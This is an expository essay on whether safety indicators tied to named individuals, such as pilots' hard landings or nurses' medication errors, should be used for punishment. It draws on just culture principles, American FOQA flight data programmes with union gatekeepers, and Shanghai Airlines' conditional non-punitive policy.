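# Safety indicators on individual engineers and the risk of punitive use

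## Just culture, and what an indicator can say about a person

An individual safety indicator is a count or score of safety-related events that an organisation can link to one named person. Examples include a pilot's hard landings, a nurse's medication errors, and the safety checks that an engineer at a software company or an AI laboratory failed. Organisations collect these figures to find hazards before somebody gets hurt. Managers can also use them to decide who loses a bonus or a job, and staff who expect that have good reason to keep quiet about what went wrong. Civil aviation addresses this conflict with a policy called just culture, under which people are not punished for honest errors but remain answerable for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

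In a hypothetical landing, an airliner's recorder registers a peak load of 1.7 g, or 1.7 times ordinary gravity. The airline has chosen a limit of 1.6 g, so the landing is an exceedance, a recorded flight value outside a set limit. Airlines find exceedances through flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from ordinary flights, and the airline has recorded this one against the captain's name.

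At least four explanations fit the reading. A gust may have dropped the aircraft in the last few metres. The captain may have been on her fifth early start in a row and raised the nose a second too late. She may have come from a conversion course that taught the manoeuvre badly. Or she may have ignored two calls from her first officer to abandon a poor approach, because she wanted to get home. Only the last is recklessness, and the recorder logs 1.7 g in all four cases. The rest of the recording (speed, rate of descent, wind) would help rule out some of these explanations, though it would not show how she had slept. A low reading does not clear anybody either, since the captain who ignored the calls might, with luck, have touched down at 1.2 g and gone unnoticed.

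### What just culture judges

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), the European Parliament and Council's law on reporting safety occurrences in civil aviation, defines just culture as a culture that does not punish front-line staff and others for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", whether they did something, failed to do it or made a poor decision. This tolerance does not extend to gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. The standard for avoiding punishment therefore depends on the person, so a pilot three weeks out of a conversion course is not expected to land as well as an instructor.

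Article 16 turns the definition into a rule for employers. They may not subject staff to "any prejudice" on the basis of what an occurrence report contains, except in cases of wilful misconduct or what is called here, for short, gross negligence. Gross negligence requires a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The outcome therefore matters only in addition to a finding about how the person behaved.

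A just culture excuses less than an amnesty would. James Reason, the Manchester psychologist whose work underlies most versions of the idea, wrote the foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, unions and regulators. He objected that the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s failed to confront people who wilfully took dangerous risks and offered no way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones. He also reported that aviation organisations that had tried to draw this distinction estimated that only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events were culpable. He gave no data for the figure, so it is rough.

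Reason draws the distinction with the substitution test, in which peers judge whether an equally motivated, competent and qualified colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the investigator still has to ask whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error before considering negligence. The tired captain very likely passes, since most pilots on a fifth early start would sometimes be a second late, while the captain who overrode two warnings very likely fails.

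Asking whether a peer would have done the same has a known weakness, because a whole workforce can pass the test by taking the same shortcut. This happens often. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, cites one American airline where more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy, and another where more than half of pilot errors did. In maintenance, most of these breaches had become normal practice over time, without the staff realising how much risk they added. In such cases, the fact that a peer would have done the same is good evidence that the problem is the shared practice rather than the individual.

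David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who moved from aviation safety to health care, sorted behaviour into four overlapping kinds in that primer: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on an American government site for patient safety, he had settled on three classes:

- Human error is inadvertent. A driver drifts over the speed limit without noticing.
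- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person believes to be safe or justified. A nurse skips the second identity check because she knows who her patient is.
- Recklessness is a choice to put others in harm's way. A drunk driver shares the road with a family in a minivan.

Marx would redesign the system around human error, add coaching for at-risk behaviour, and punish only recklessness. He would punish recklessness equally whether or not anyone was harmed, because people control the risks they take but not the outcomes. On that view, the captain who ignored the warnings deserves the same response at 1.2 g as at 1.7 g, but an airline that relies on the g reading will respond that way only when the reading happens to be high.

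### From a crossed threshold to an inquiry

The argument against punishing people on an indicator alone can now be set out in steps.

1. Under a just culture, a person should suffer only for conduct, meaning what they chose to do, given what they knew and the conditions they worked in.
2. An individual safety indicator records outcomes (a 1.7 g touchdown) or deviations (an approach flown too fast).
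3. Different conduct can produce the same outcome or deviation, and the same conduct can produce different ones.
4. So a crossed threshold, the value of an indicator at which someone must act, leaves the question of conduct open. It can justify an inquiry, and it cannot replace the inquiry's finding.

Some recorded events do closely reflect a person's choice, and these challenge the argument. Marx describes a blood-bank technologist who disliked her supervisor, skipped the second check that a supervisor would have had to make, and forged an absent colleague's initials to hide it. A log of forged initials would come close to a log of conduct. But most deviations are unlike that, including deliberate ones. Marx also describes a junior hospital worker who drew a patient's blood and knowingly broke the rule that she label the tubes at the bedside, because the bright light upset the patient. At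 the nurses' station she picked up a stranger's tube by mistake and labelled that too, and the patient had a moderately severe transfusion reaction. A count of rule violations would include one event for each woman, but Marx classes the technologist as reckless and the hospital worker as not, because the hospital worker saw no serious risk in what she was doing.

Marx reports that a hospital in Dallas once based discipline for nurses' medication errors directly on a points score. Each error carried up to 5 points for its type, up to 6 for the route by which the drug was given and up to 6 for the class of drug. The hospital then added points for the harm to the patient: 5 for no harm, 15 for moderate injury, 25 for severe injury and 70 for death. Points accumulated, and a nurse received a written warning from 19 points and a compulsory remedial review from 37. Above 55, she could be dismissed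 for gross negligence.

The worst possible error scored 22 points if it harmed nobody, which earned a warning. The mildest possible error scored 4 points before the outcome and 74 if the patient died, well past the line for gross negligence. The table had no entry for what the nurse knew or intended, or whether she was sober. Gross negligence is a judgement about a state of mind and a standard of care, but here it meant only a score above a threshold.

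The hardest objection concerns repetition. A gust may explain one hard landing. But suppose a captain has six in a year, while colleagues who fly the same aircraft on the same routes as often as she does have one or none. (Exposure, the amount of risky work each person does, must be equal for this comparison, since a pilot who lands twice as often should have twice as many hard landings.) Chance and weather now look like poor explanations, and it seems unreasonable to insist that the count is unrelated to her conduct.

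Six exceedances are some evidence that a pilot is reckless. Suppose the starting probability of recklessness is Reason's 10 per cent, although that figure counts acts and not people, and that a reckless pilot is five times as likely as any other to have six exceedances. The odds of recklessness then rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36 per cent. An airline would be negligent to ignore that probability, but if it punished every such pilot for recklessness, it would be wrong in about two cases out of three.

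Repeated errors do not rule out the other explanations either. Marx finds two sources of repeated error. Some jobs lead anyone who holds them to make repeated errors, for example when drugs on a ward are badly labelled. Some people go through a bad period, for instance after a bereavement, and a person who has just made a serious error may be more likely to make another. Reason also gives repetition limited weight. In his decision tree, which GAIN reproduces, the investigator considers the history of unsafe acts last, after the person has passed the substitution test. A bad history at that point still leads to a finding of blameless error, followed by training or counselling.

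Repetition matters more once somebody has held the inquiry and told the pilot what she is doing and why it is dangerous. If she carries on, she can no longer say that she was unaware of the risk, so behaviour that was at-risk in March may be reckless in September. The airline can show that she knew because it has a record of the conversation, which the seventh exceedance alone would not have shown.

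### Reports and recordings

Voluntary reporting depends on people choosing to report. European law also requires captains to report some occurrences within 72 hours, including landing occurrences that may pose a significant risk. This duty has limited effect because often only the person concerned knows that there is anything to report. The Finnish transport agency Traficom notes in its guidance *Just culture* that how much people disclose about their own actions depends on how much they want to share.

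An automatic indicator works differently because the recorder logs 1.7 g and the captain cannot withhold it. The legal protection also differs, because Article 16 shields people from prejudice based on information "supplied by the reporter", and the regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, which excludes a recorder.

Fear stops people from reporting errors. Marx cites testimony to Congress by Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor, that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors, and that staff often reported only what they could not conceal. The pilots' federation IFALPA also says, in *Positive Safety Culture* (2021), that many incidents go unreported because crews fear penalties from managers or regulators. IFALPA has an interest in the matter because it represents the people who would face those penalties, but the European Parliament and Council also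 give fear of self-incrimination as a reason for protecting people who report. Their protections have applied since November 2015, but the problem remains. For their bachelor thesis, *Just Culture, a misunderstood "success"?*, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 European airline captains. They found goodwill towards just culture but concluded that its potential for reporting was still unrealised.

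People can't avoid an automatic indicator by staying silent, so those who fear it change the behaviour it measures. A captain who dreads the g reading at touchdown can improve her figures without making the airline safer. She can hold the aircraft just above the runway for longer, which softens the landing but uses up runway she may need for stopping. She can also decline to let a junior colleague practise landings.

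Marx, however, quotes the American Law Institute's commentary on its model criminal code, which defends some punishment of negligence because the prospect of it gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". A fine for hard landings would no doubt make pilots more attentive, but a penalty tied to a number rewards care about the number. If pilots could improve the reading without improving the landing, the fine would give them a reason to do so.

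Fear of the recording also stops crews from explaining why they flew as they did, which the recorder cannot show. Only the crew can explain that they were exhausted, or that everybody at their base flies the approach that way. Marx raises this about the mislabelled blood: if the worker had expected discipline for breaking procedure, would she have claimed that she followed it and had no idea how the mistake happened? An airline that punishes crews for exceedances still has its data, but without their explanations it has to guess which of the four landings it is looking at.

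### What counts as punitive use

An indicator is used punitively whenever a person loses pay, rank, duties or reputation because of the indicator itself, without a separate finding about their conduct. This definition is based on the effect on the person because an employer can deny a purpose more easily than it can deny a pay cut. Marx, by contrast, defines discipline by its purpose, as harm that an authority imposes to deter.

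Compulsory retraining is the most disputed case. Traficom holds that additional training is a measure to keep future operations safe, not a penalty, and Marx lists retraining among his non-punitive tools. They are right about training that is paid, private and followed by a return to work. But the Dallas hospital's remedial review was also training, and it came between a written warning and dismissal, as every nurse who attended would have known. Retraining that goes on a disciplinary record, or costs a pilot her flying pay, is punitive if only the count triggered it.

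Marx would also allow a manager to move someone with an abnormal error rate to other work, and would not call this punishment. That is too generous under the definition used here, which counts duties among the things a person can lose. The move is punitive unless someone has examined the events and found a reason for it.

Naming is harder to judge because it carries no formal penalty. An investigator needs the captain's name to ask her what happened, and the European Parliament and Council let an organisation share personal details beyond its designated safety staff only where an investigation absolutely requires it. A list of names on the crew-room wall does not help any investigation, and the people on it lose standing. Marx thought public condemnation might be worse than the formal sanction, and Shanghai Airlines came to regard naming a crew as a punishment in itself.

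Taking away a bonus seems clearly punitive, since a bonus is pay. Employers sometimes answer that nobody is entitled to a bonus and that withholding a reward differs from imposing a fine. But a pilot who loses the money will not see much difference, and she will have the same motive to hold the aircraft off the runway. Losing the chance of promotion is punitive too. An American airline's policy from 1996, which Marx reprints, barred anyone involved in a mishap from promotion for eighteen months, with no exception for people who were not at fault.

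### Who draws the line

All of this assumes that somebody can tell an honest error from gross negligence. According to EATM's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2008), a guide for European air traffic control, every definition of just culture draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks the line has received too much attention and the people who draw it too little; he called a 2009 article *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* he imagines a prosecutor who assures everyone that he knows negligence when he sees it. "But does he?" Dekker asks. "Does anybody?" His point is that "gross negligence" is a label that someone with authority applies afterwards, knowing how things turned out, and that someone with different interests might not apply it.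 He does not think it is a property that an investigator finds in the act itself.

The evidence mostly supports him. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, a study based on interviews and surveys at airlines in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, found that the two groups differed on both culpability and where the line falls. In the PSNet interview, Marx describes hospitals where staff judge the same lapse in hand-washing very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse committed it. He also accepts that what counts as reckless depends largely on the local culture. A surgeon's refusal to scrub before an operation is considered unacceptable, while a doctor who skips hand-washing on about half of his rounds attracts no comment. ECRI reports in *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* that hospital leaders can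 often define the three classes correctly, yet their own personnel policies set up an unjust disciplinary process.

The position of the line still matters, because a published line limits what the person drawing it can do. Under the European text, a manager who wants to demote the captain because of what she wrote in an occurrence report must show wilful misconduct or manifest disregard of an obvious risk, and he will fail if the cause was a gust or a bad roster. If he knows of the landing only from the recorder, Article 16 does not prevent the demotion, and any such limit has to come from the rules that govern flight data. The regulation also involves other people in drawing the line. Each organisation must consult staff representatives before it adopts its internal rules on just culture, and each member state must designate a body to which employees can complain. Reason's test leaves the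 comparison to peers. Someone still has to make the judgement that Dekker distrusts, but they must give reasons that other people can check.

His question applies with more force to indicators than to verdicts. Somebody chose 1.6 g as a threshold, and somebody in Dallas decided, before any particular nurse made an error, that a patient's death would score 70 points and an untouched patient 5. A threshold still looks impersonal, because once it exists anyone can see who has crossed it. Consulting staff about the meaning of gross negligence will not protect them much if a safety department then writes the scoring table on its own.

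## American flight data monitoring: keeping names from managers

American airlines limit who can find out which captain made a landing like that 1.7 g touchdown. Their form of flight data monitoring is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a demonstration programme in 1995, and participation is still voluntary. Under the usual arrangement, only one person, the gatekeeper, can link a recording to a named crew. The gatekeeper normally belongs to the pilots' union, so managers learn that somebody landed hard but not who it was.

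Pilots had already seen an automatic monitor used for discipline. In American air traffic control, software that controllers and pilots called the "snitch patch" alerted managers whenever two aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed. Managers then decided whether a controller or a pilot was responsible, and a pilot they held responsible could have his licence suspended. The software was officially meant to reduce errors, but managers routinely used it for discipline, according to *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs Among Small-Scale Operators* (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012), which relies on a 1986 magazine article for this claim.

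### From the recorder to the training room

Suppose the captain from the hypothetical landing flies for an American airline that follows the FAA's Advisory Circular 120-82, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which describes good practice but does not require it. Her aircraft carries a quick access recorder, which can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement and is easier to download data from than the crash-proof recorder. Mechanics collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft sends it wirelessly. The file still contains details such as the date and flight number, so anyone with the crew roster could work out her name.

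The file goes to the airline's FOQA office, usually part of its flight safety department. Software there hides the identifying details during the first stage of processing. It also compares the recorded values with the airline's chosen limits and flags the landing because 1.7 g is above the 1.6 g limit. The analysts who read the flag see a hard landing without the details that would let them identify the captain.

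They then check that the event is real. A faulty sensor can produce a false reading, and a true reading can have an innocent explanation. In the FAA's example, an aircraft appears to stray far from the radio beam guiding it to a runway, but the crew is properly switching to a parallel runway. A monitoring team then reviews the remaining events, also without seeing names. Its members are experienced pilots who represent the airline and, where there is one, the union.

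The same team works with the analyst to adjust the limits, so pilots' representatives help to make a decision that a safety department might otherwise make alone. An airline that wants FAA approval lists the limits in the plan it submits.

Airlines record most exceedances only as statistics. They can set several levels for the same event. In the FAA's example, an airline might just count the event and watch the trend if an aircraft banks past 45 degrees, but at 60 degrees the team might want to hear from the crew.

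Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. The union chooses the gatekeeper, who is typically a line captain, meaning one who flies the ordinary schedule. He can recover the pilot's name securely, but only for a limited period, and he normally contacts the pilot himself. If he calls a pilot about a 1.7 g landing, he is the only person in the process who knows that the landing was hers.

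AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the call as a fact-finding conversation. The gatekeeper asks whether the crew remembers the flight and whether fatigue or a disagreement in the cockpit played a part. He may invite them to watch a replay, sometimes with air traffic control radar and radio recordings, and the event may turn out to have begun with a misunderstood radio call. At this point the gatekeeper can begin to separate the four explanations for the hard landing. The captain has less reason to hide her run of early starts from a colleague who will not pass her name to her manager.

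The gatekeeper can then report the explanation to the team without naming the pilot. According to AOPA, the airline discards the identifying data once the inquiry is over, the pilot's file contains no record of the inquiry, and she needs no extra training. This is a popular account of common practice, and the FAA lets each airline set its own rules on how long to keep data. The FAA also lists changes to crew training among the possible corrective measures.

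In the FAA's experience, combined data from many flights reveal more about the root causes of systemic problems than the details of any one flight. An analyst might average the maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet for each airport and aircraft type. If every type descends too fast at one airport, the approach there is probably the problem. If only one type does, the analyst would look at that aircraft or at how the airline trains its crews. The remedy may be new training, a new procedure or redesigned equipment. Neither the managers of training, operations and maintenance nor the FAA's local office needs crew members' names to review these trends. The managers see the trends at regular meetings, preferably monthly, and the FAA's office sees them at least every quarter.

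Pilots' names are harder to keep from managers after a hard landing, because mechanics may have to inspect that particular aircraft. The FAA expects the airline to notify the mechanics immediately when a reading exceeds a limit that requires an inspection. Anyone who knows which aircraft landed hard, and roughly when, can look up who was flying it.

The arrangement also makes repeated exceedances by the same pilot hard to see. A captain's six exceedances in a year appear in the statistics as six separate events, and only a gatekeeper could notice that they belong to one person. If the airline destroys the link after each inquiry, even the gatekeeper may miss the pattern, and the airline will have no record that somebody has already warned the captain. An airline that follows AOPA's description largely gives up individual indicators to prevent their punitive use. It accepts that a reckless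 pilot may go unnoticed for longer so that other pilots are more likely to explain events honestly.

### Whom the federal rule binds

Section 13.401 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (FOQA), limits how the FAA can use flight data. Except for "criminal or deliberate acts", the head of the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action, such as a fine or the suspension of a licence, against an airline or its employees. Nothing in the section stops an airline from demoting or dismissing a pilot because of a recorded landing. The rule is therefore narrower than AOPA's description of federal law, which says that "the FAA or the airlines" are forbidden to use recorder data for discipline.

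Lowe and colleagues, who worked for the FAA, read the regulation the same way. They state that it does not address discipline within an airline, and that the company and the union must settle this in the agreement that permits the data collection. Where pilots have no union agreement, the FAA asks in its circular for a company policy that protects them against "disciplinary or other pejorative action". But the circular is guidance and, by its own terms, adds no regulatory requirements.

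The federal rule may still put some indirect pressure on employers. To keep its protection from enforcement, an airline must "submit, maintain, and adhere to" an FAA-approved plan, which under the circular should include the union agreement or company policy. An airline that punished pilots in breach of its plan could therefore risk losing that protection. This would be an odd remedy for the pilots, because they would lose the protection too.

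A pilot's protection from her own managers thus depends on where she works. *Pilots*, a Seattle Times report by Gates, covers a dispute at Horizon Air in which the union accused managers of misusing the data and the company denied it. Gates writes that airlines can penalise or even dismiss pilots over a serious enough incident. Such a penalty could be compatible with just culture if somebody had made a finding about the pilot's conduct, but the federal rule does not require one.

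The FAA originally sought more power to use the data. Its proposal of July 2000 barred it from using the data in "punitive" enforcement but allowed "remedial" enforcement, which is meant to correct a problem. Airlines and unions objected strongly. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) summarises their view that the remedial clause "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness" of such programmes. They had also warned that they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations, and Congress had directed the agency to propose it. The FAA dropped the distinction between punitive and remedial enforcement in the final rule. The dispute resembles the one over compulsory retraining.

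Unlike the European regulation on occurrence reports, the exception for criminal or deliberate acts does not mention gross negligence. A pilot who carelessly disregarded an obvious risk would apparently keep the protection, unless the act was also a crime.

On the other hand, the section defines three terms but not "deliberate", which could cover a great deal. The hospital worker who mislabelled the blood deliberately broke the bedside rule, but Marx did not think her reckless. If every knowing breach counted as deliberate, many ordinary shortcuts would lose the protection.

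The protection has other limits:

- It covers only approved programmes. An airline may run one without approval, but the FAA could then use the data against its pilots if it obtained them.
- It covers the data and not the event. The FAA said in 2001 that it would use the trends to decide where to send its inspectors, and that it could take enforcement action over what they saw. If the figures reveal fast approaches at one airport, an inspector can go there and watch for them.
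- The FAA may withdraw approval if an airline ignores hazards that the data reveal, fails to correct a continuing pattern of violations after notice, or wilfully breaks the rules. Data collected after the withdrawal lose the protection.
- It does not bind the courts. Lowe and colleagues describe two rulings from 1997, both after fatal crashes. A federal court in South Carolina refused to treat voluntarily collected safety data as privileged, while one in Florida recognised a limited privilege and did not make the airline hand over its data.

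If the FAA could not withdraw approval, an airline could collect evidence of danger, do nothing and still be protected. The FAA gave up using the data against individuals, but it can still insist that the airline deal with what it finds.

### Feedback without names

The strongest evidence that such a programme can change how people fly comes from a survey of the FAA's own pilots. The agency's Office of Aviation System Standards employed about 180 of them and had run a full FOQA programme since 2006. In early 2010, Lowe and colleagues invited them all to complete the anonymous survey, and 83 did. The table shows how many agreed with each statement, out of those who expressed an opinion.

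| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The programme will make our operations safer | 70 of 79 (89%) |
| The data will improve pilot training | 70 of 82 (85%) |
| Only gatekeepers can see who was flying | 57 of 78 (73%) |
| I trust management not to misuse the data against individuals | 49 of 79 (62%) |
| I worry that the data could come out in a civil lawsuit | 53 of 72 (74%) |
| I worry about use of the data for discipline | 38 of 78 (49%) |
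| I worry about use of the data for enforcement | 37 of 80 (46%) |
| The programme harms, or will harm, morale | 23 of 77 (30%) |

Many pilots evidently thought the programme useful but also worried about what somebody might do with the data. About half the group agreed with most of the negative statements, and the rest disagreed with most of them.

According to the researchers, these pilots had extremely strong protection against discipline, and the FAA had an established record of keeping its promise on enforcement. Yet nearly half of the pilots still worried. The researchers suggest that pilots may have trusted the current gatekeeper but feared an unknown successor, though the survey did not test this. More than a quarter of those with an opinion did not believe that only gatekeepers could see the names, so the main safeguard can't have reassured them much.

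The percentages are only a rough guide to what all 180 pilots thought. More than half did not reply, and a pilot could have replied twice. The invitation came from the director of the pilots' own office, who had helped to design the questionnaire. The director's involvement might have kept the most distrustful pilots away or given them a reason to take part.

In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether feedback reduced exceedances. Every quarter or so, the office sent all its pilots a report on recent trends, which explained why certain exceedances were dangerous and how to avoid them. The researchers examined monthly figures for the Learjet 60 fleet from July 2006 to November 2010, a period with 5,194 flights. They chose two of the roughly 53 kinds of event that the office monitored, both common and with unchanged definitions: descending too fast between 400 and 1,200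 feet above the ground, and flying too fast below 10,000 feet. They divided each month's counts by the number of flights, so that more flying alone would not raise the figures.

Both rates had been falling steadily since the programme began, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to remove the general trend and the carry-over from one month to the next. They then tested whether each report that mentioned the event was followed by a lasting change in the rate.

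This produced 20 estimates, 11 for descent and 9 for speed. Fifteen were falls, of which seven were statistically significant, one of them barely. None of the five rises was significant. With 20 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so seven in the same direction is well above what chance would explain if the model is right.

The significant falls ranged from 0.061 to 0.116 for descent, and the two for speed were 0.056 and 0.068. If these are exceedances per flight, the largest fall is about 12 fewer exceedances per 100 flights, in a fleet that flew about 98 times a month. This conversion is rough because the model uses changes in the rate, not the rate itself. The researchers withheld the monthly rates to protect confidentiality, so readers can't calculate the proportional improvement. A fall of 12 per 100 flights would be an 80% reduction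 from a starting rate of 15 but a 15% reduction from 80.

The study had no control group of similar pilots who flew over the same period without receiving the reports. If a new training course or a change in the kind of flying lowered the rates at the same time as a report went out, the model could not separate that effect from the report's. The reports also drew attention to events that had increased in the previous quarter, and an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a more normal one even without a report. The researchers reduced this problem by looking for lasting shifts, but they could not rule it out.

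The largest effect for each of the two events followed the report of 1 September 2006. Both estimates are among the least certain, because the data went back only to July, and two months of data give very little basis for estimating what the rate would have been without the report.

The reports of February and May 2008 discussed fast descents but not excess speed, and descent exceedances fell significantly after each. The study does not check whether speed exceedances also fell over the same months, which would have provided a partial comparison. If they had stayed level, the case that the reports reduced descent exceedances would be much stronger. If they had fallen too, something other than the reports was probably involved.

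Lowe and colleagues stress that the improvement did not require identifying a pilot, disciplining anyone or publishing the findings. If so, exceedances can fall substantially without actual punishment. No group of pilots flew under a punitive policy, so it is unknown whether punishment would have made exceedances fall faster or slower. Nearly half the pilots surveyed worried about discipline, so fear may have contributed to the decline. Fewer exceedances do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, which are far too rare in a fleet of this size to measure.

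A similar story from Alaska Airlines has much weaker support. A senior captain told Gates that, after an FAA directive on Boeing 737s in 2002, the airline instructed its pilots not to deploy the spoilers, the panels on top of the wings that reduce lift, above 270 knots. The following month, the FOQA data showed 45 breaches, most lasting only seconds. The airline posted the figure for all its pilots, and the next month there was one breach.

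This is one anonymous captain's recollection from long after the event, and it doesn't give the number of flights in either month. The rule was also new, so breaches might have dropped as pilots got used to it. But the story is plausible, and it illustrates why an airline might not need the names. The most likely explanation for 45 breaches in the first month of a new rule is that many pilots had kept an old habit. One notice could reach all of them, including those not yet caught, while 45 separate disciplinary cases would have taken far longer and made the rest of the workforce afraid of the recorder.

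### The programme in 2026

In 2001 only twelve American carriers, nearly all of them major airlines, had FOQA programmes, and the FAA expected the whole industry to follow within twenty years. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in January, lists 69 air carriers, but that total includes 12 new programmes that the agency expects. The accompanying *Supporting Statement A* puts the current number at 57, with another 4 awaiting approval, and forecasts 69 in three years. It also replaces "air carriers" with "operators" to include more types of licence holder, so some of the 57 may not be airlines in the ordinary sense.

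Flight data monitoring has spread most slowly among small companies. Lowe and colleagues cite a 2010 government audit that found airlines with approved programmes already operated most scheduled flights, but only 17 per cent of smaller carriers had one. The auditors identified pilots' fear of misuse as a main obstacle to voluntary safety programmes, though mainly to those in which pilots report their own errors.

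The FAA received one comment on its January notice about renewing its authority to collect the information. It came from the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots at 42 American and Canadian airlines. Jangelis (2026), the union's aviation safety chair, supported the renewal in a letter of 30 March. He wrote that the plan each airline files "helps build pilot trust", and said it was critical that the FAA keep reviewing existing programmes as well as new ones. The union has reason to care about that review, because the plan sets out an airline's promises about discipline. But the consultation was about paperwork, and the letter does not discuss how well airlines have kept those promises.

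## Shanghai Airlines: the same flight data under two policies

Unlike American airlines, Chinese airlines had to monitor their flights even without an agreement with their pilots on who could see the names. In 1997 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the national regulator, told every airline to fit quick access recorders to all aircraft that could take them. It wanted to speed up investigations, because reading a crash-proof recorder meant removing it and leaving it at a laboratory for several days. The CAAC let each airline decide what to do with recordings of ordinary flights, so airlines could punish pilots for exceedances.

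Shanghai Airlines did so until 2005, when it tried a milder policy on the same kind of data. This account relies on one source, Rosenkrans's *Fairly Disciplined* (2009), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. The article draws mainly on Fan Hai-xiang, the manager who designed the new policy, and quotes no line pilots.

### Five years of punishment

Shanghai Airlines began monitoring flight data in 2000, somewhat later than other large Chinese airlines. It focused on hard landings, long landings, unstable approaches, fast descents and high speed at low altitude. When the software flagged a flight, Fan's staff analysed the data and interviewed the crew. The pilots' manager then called them in and punished them, and the airline sent the whole fleet a notice naming them. Managers chose the penalty themselves, so pilots with equally severe exceedances could receive different punishments.

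Fan says crews responded by telling interviewers as little as possible, to avoid making trouble for themselves or their colleagues, and that any information was often two or three weeks old. Crews filed four event reports in all of 2004.

Captains also did more of the flying themselves, because the airline punished both pilots when a first officer made a mistake. This may even have improved the exceedance figures, since captains are usually more practised. But first officers need landings to become competent captains, and the exceedance figures would not show that they were getting fewer.

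Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China who presented the case with Fan, thought the "QAR police" (QAR stands for quick access recorder) damaged crews' judgement, but he offered no measurements. By 2003 the CAAC had also decided that something was wrong, and it called on airlines to start non-punitive programmes.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, made flight data analysis compulsory for operators of aeroplanes above 27,000 kg from January 2005. ICAO's *Guidance on the Establishment of a Flight Data Analysis Programme* describes the required programme as non-punitive. Shanghai's trial also began in 2005, so Fan's persuasion may not fully explain it.

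### Protection with three conditions

Fan had visited non-punitive programmes in several Western countries. When he presented his ideas at an ICAO seminar in 2004, the audience asked whether his system would be punitive or non-punitive, and he answered that it would be "less punitive". They also asked why an airline should ever circulate names. He conceded that naming a crew was a punishment and said changing the practice would be difficult.

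The airline's senior managers refused to stop naming pilots for the most serious exceedances, but they agreed that middle managers should solve the underlying problems instead of disciplining individuals. Some middle managers resisted. After the first notice without names, the manager of two Boeing 737 fleets asked Fan who had made the mistake. He explained that he would do nothing in his own fleets if the pilot belonged to another manager's. Naming had evidently given him a reason to ignore a hazard that his own pilots might share.

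The airline tried the new policy in 2005, adopted it fully in 2006 and called it "conditional nonpunitive". A crew with a minor or moderate exceedance escaped punishment and naming if it met three conditions:

1. The crew reported the event within 48 hours.
2. The recorder data confirmed the report.
3. The crew had had no related exceedance in the previous 12 months.

The airline supplied Rosenkrans with a comparison of what a hard landing cost a crew under a typical Chinese programme and under its own.

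| Peak load | Class | Typical Chinese programme | Shanghai's conditional programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1 g | Normal landing | No action | No action |
| 1.4 g or less | Minor exceedance | Counselling | Trend monitoring only, if the crew meets all three conditions |
| 1.6 g | Moderate exceedance | Discipline at a middle manager's discretion, possibly including a fine, suspension and naming in a notice to the fleet | Counselling; middle managers do not learn the names unless the crew failed to report within 48 hours |
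| 1.8 g | Severe exceedance | As for 1.6 g | Discipline; any notice omits the names unless the event recurs or the crew failed to report within 48 hours |
| 2.0 g | Severe hard landing | As for 1.6 g | Suspension, retraining, naming and possibly a fine, even if the crew reported the event |
| Above 2.0 g, or damage | Incident or accident | Decided outside the programme | Decided outside the programme |

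The table and the article's text differ on whether crews are named after severe exceedances. In the table, the fleet does not learn the names of a crew that promptly reports a first landing at 1.8 g. In the text, every severe exceedance automatically brings a notice naming the crew. The pilot responsible also faces a fine, a 30-day suspension from flying and counselling or simulator retraining, but not dismissal. Rosenkrans may be using "severe" only for the 2.0 g step, which would remove the conflict, but does not say so.

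The loads in the table seem to be upper limits, since the minor step covers 1.4 g "or less". If so, the hypothetical captain who touched down at 1.7 g had a severe exceedance. Shanghai Airlines would discipline her whether a gust had dropped the aircraft or she had ignored two calls to abandon the approach, even if she reported the landing the same evening. If a slightly weaker gust had led to a 1.5 g landing, she would have had a private talk instead.

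A quality supervisor spoke to the crew after each confirmed exceedance and heard their explanation. He worked in the airline's flight operations department, whereas the American gatekeeper normally comes from the union. He decided whether the fleet needed a notice and whether to name the crew, but after a severe exceedance both were automatic. These automatic penalties were a punitive use of the flight data, and the ladder scaled them to the outcome, as the Dallas hospital's points table did.

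Fan defended this partly on cultural grounds. He said that people in China expect punishment for a mistake, and that pilots who had made big mistakes told him it was right to punish them but objected to punishment for minor exceedances. That may be true, though pilots talking to a manager about their own punishment have reasons to sound contrite.

The other argument for the ladder is that it restrained managers. With a fixed scale, they had to treat equal readings equally, which they had not done under the old system. Line pilots' representatives also had a say in which measurements the airline recorded and what counted as an exceedance. The airline had wanted to name crews for one type of event, and the pilots objected.

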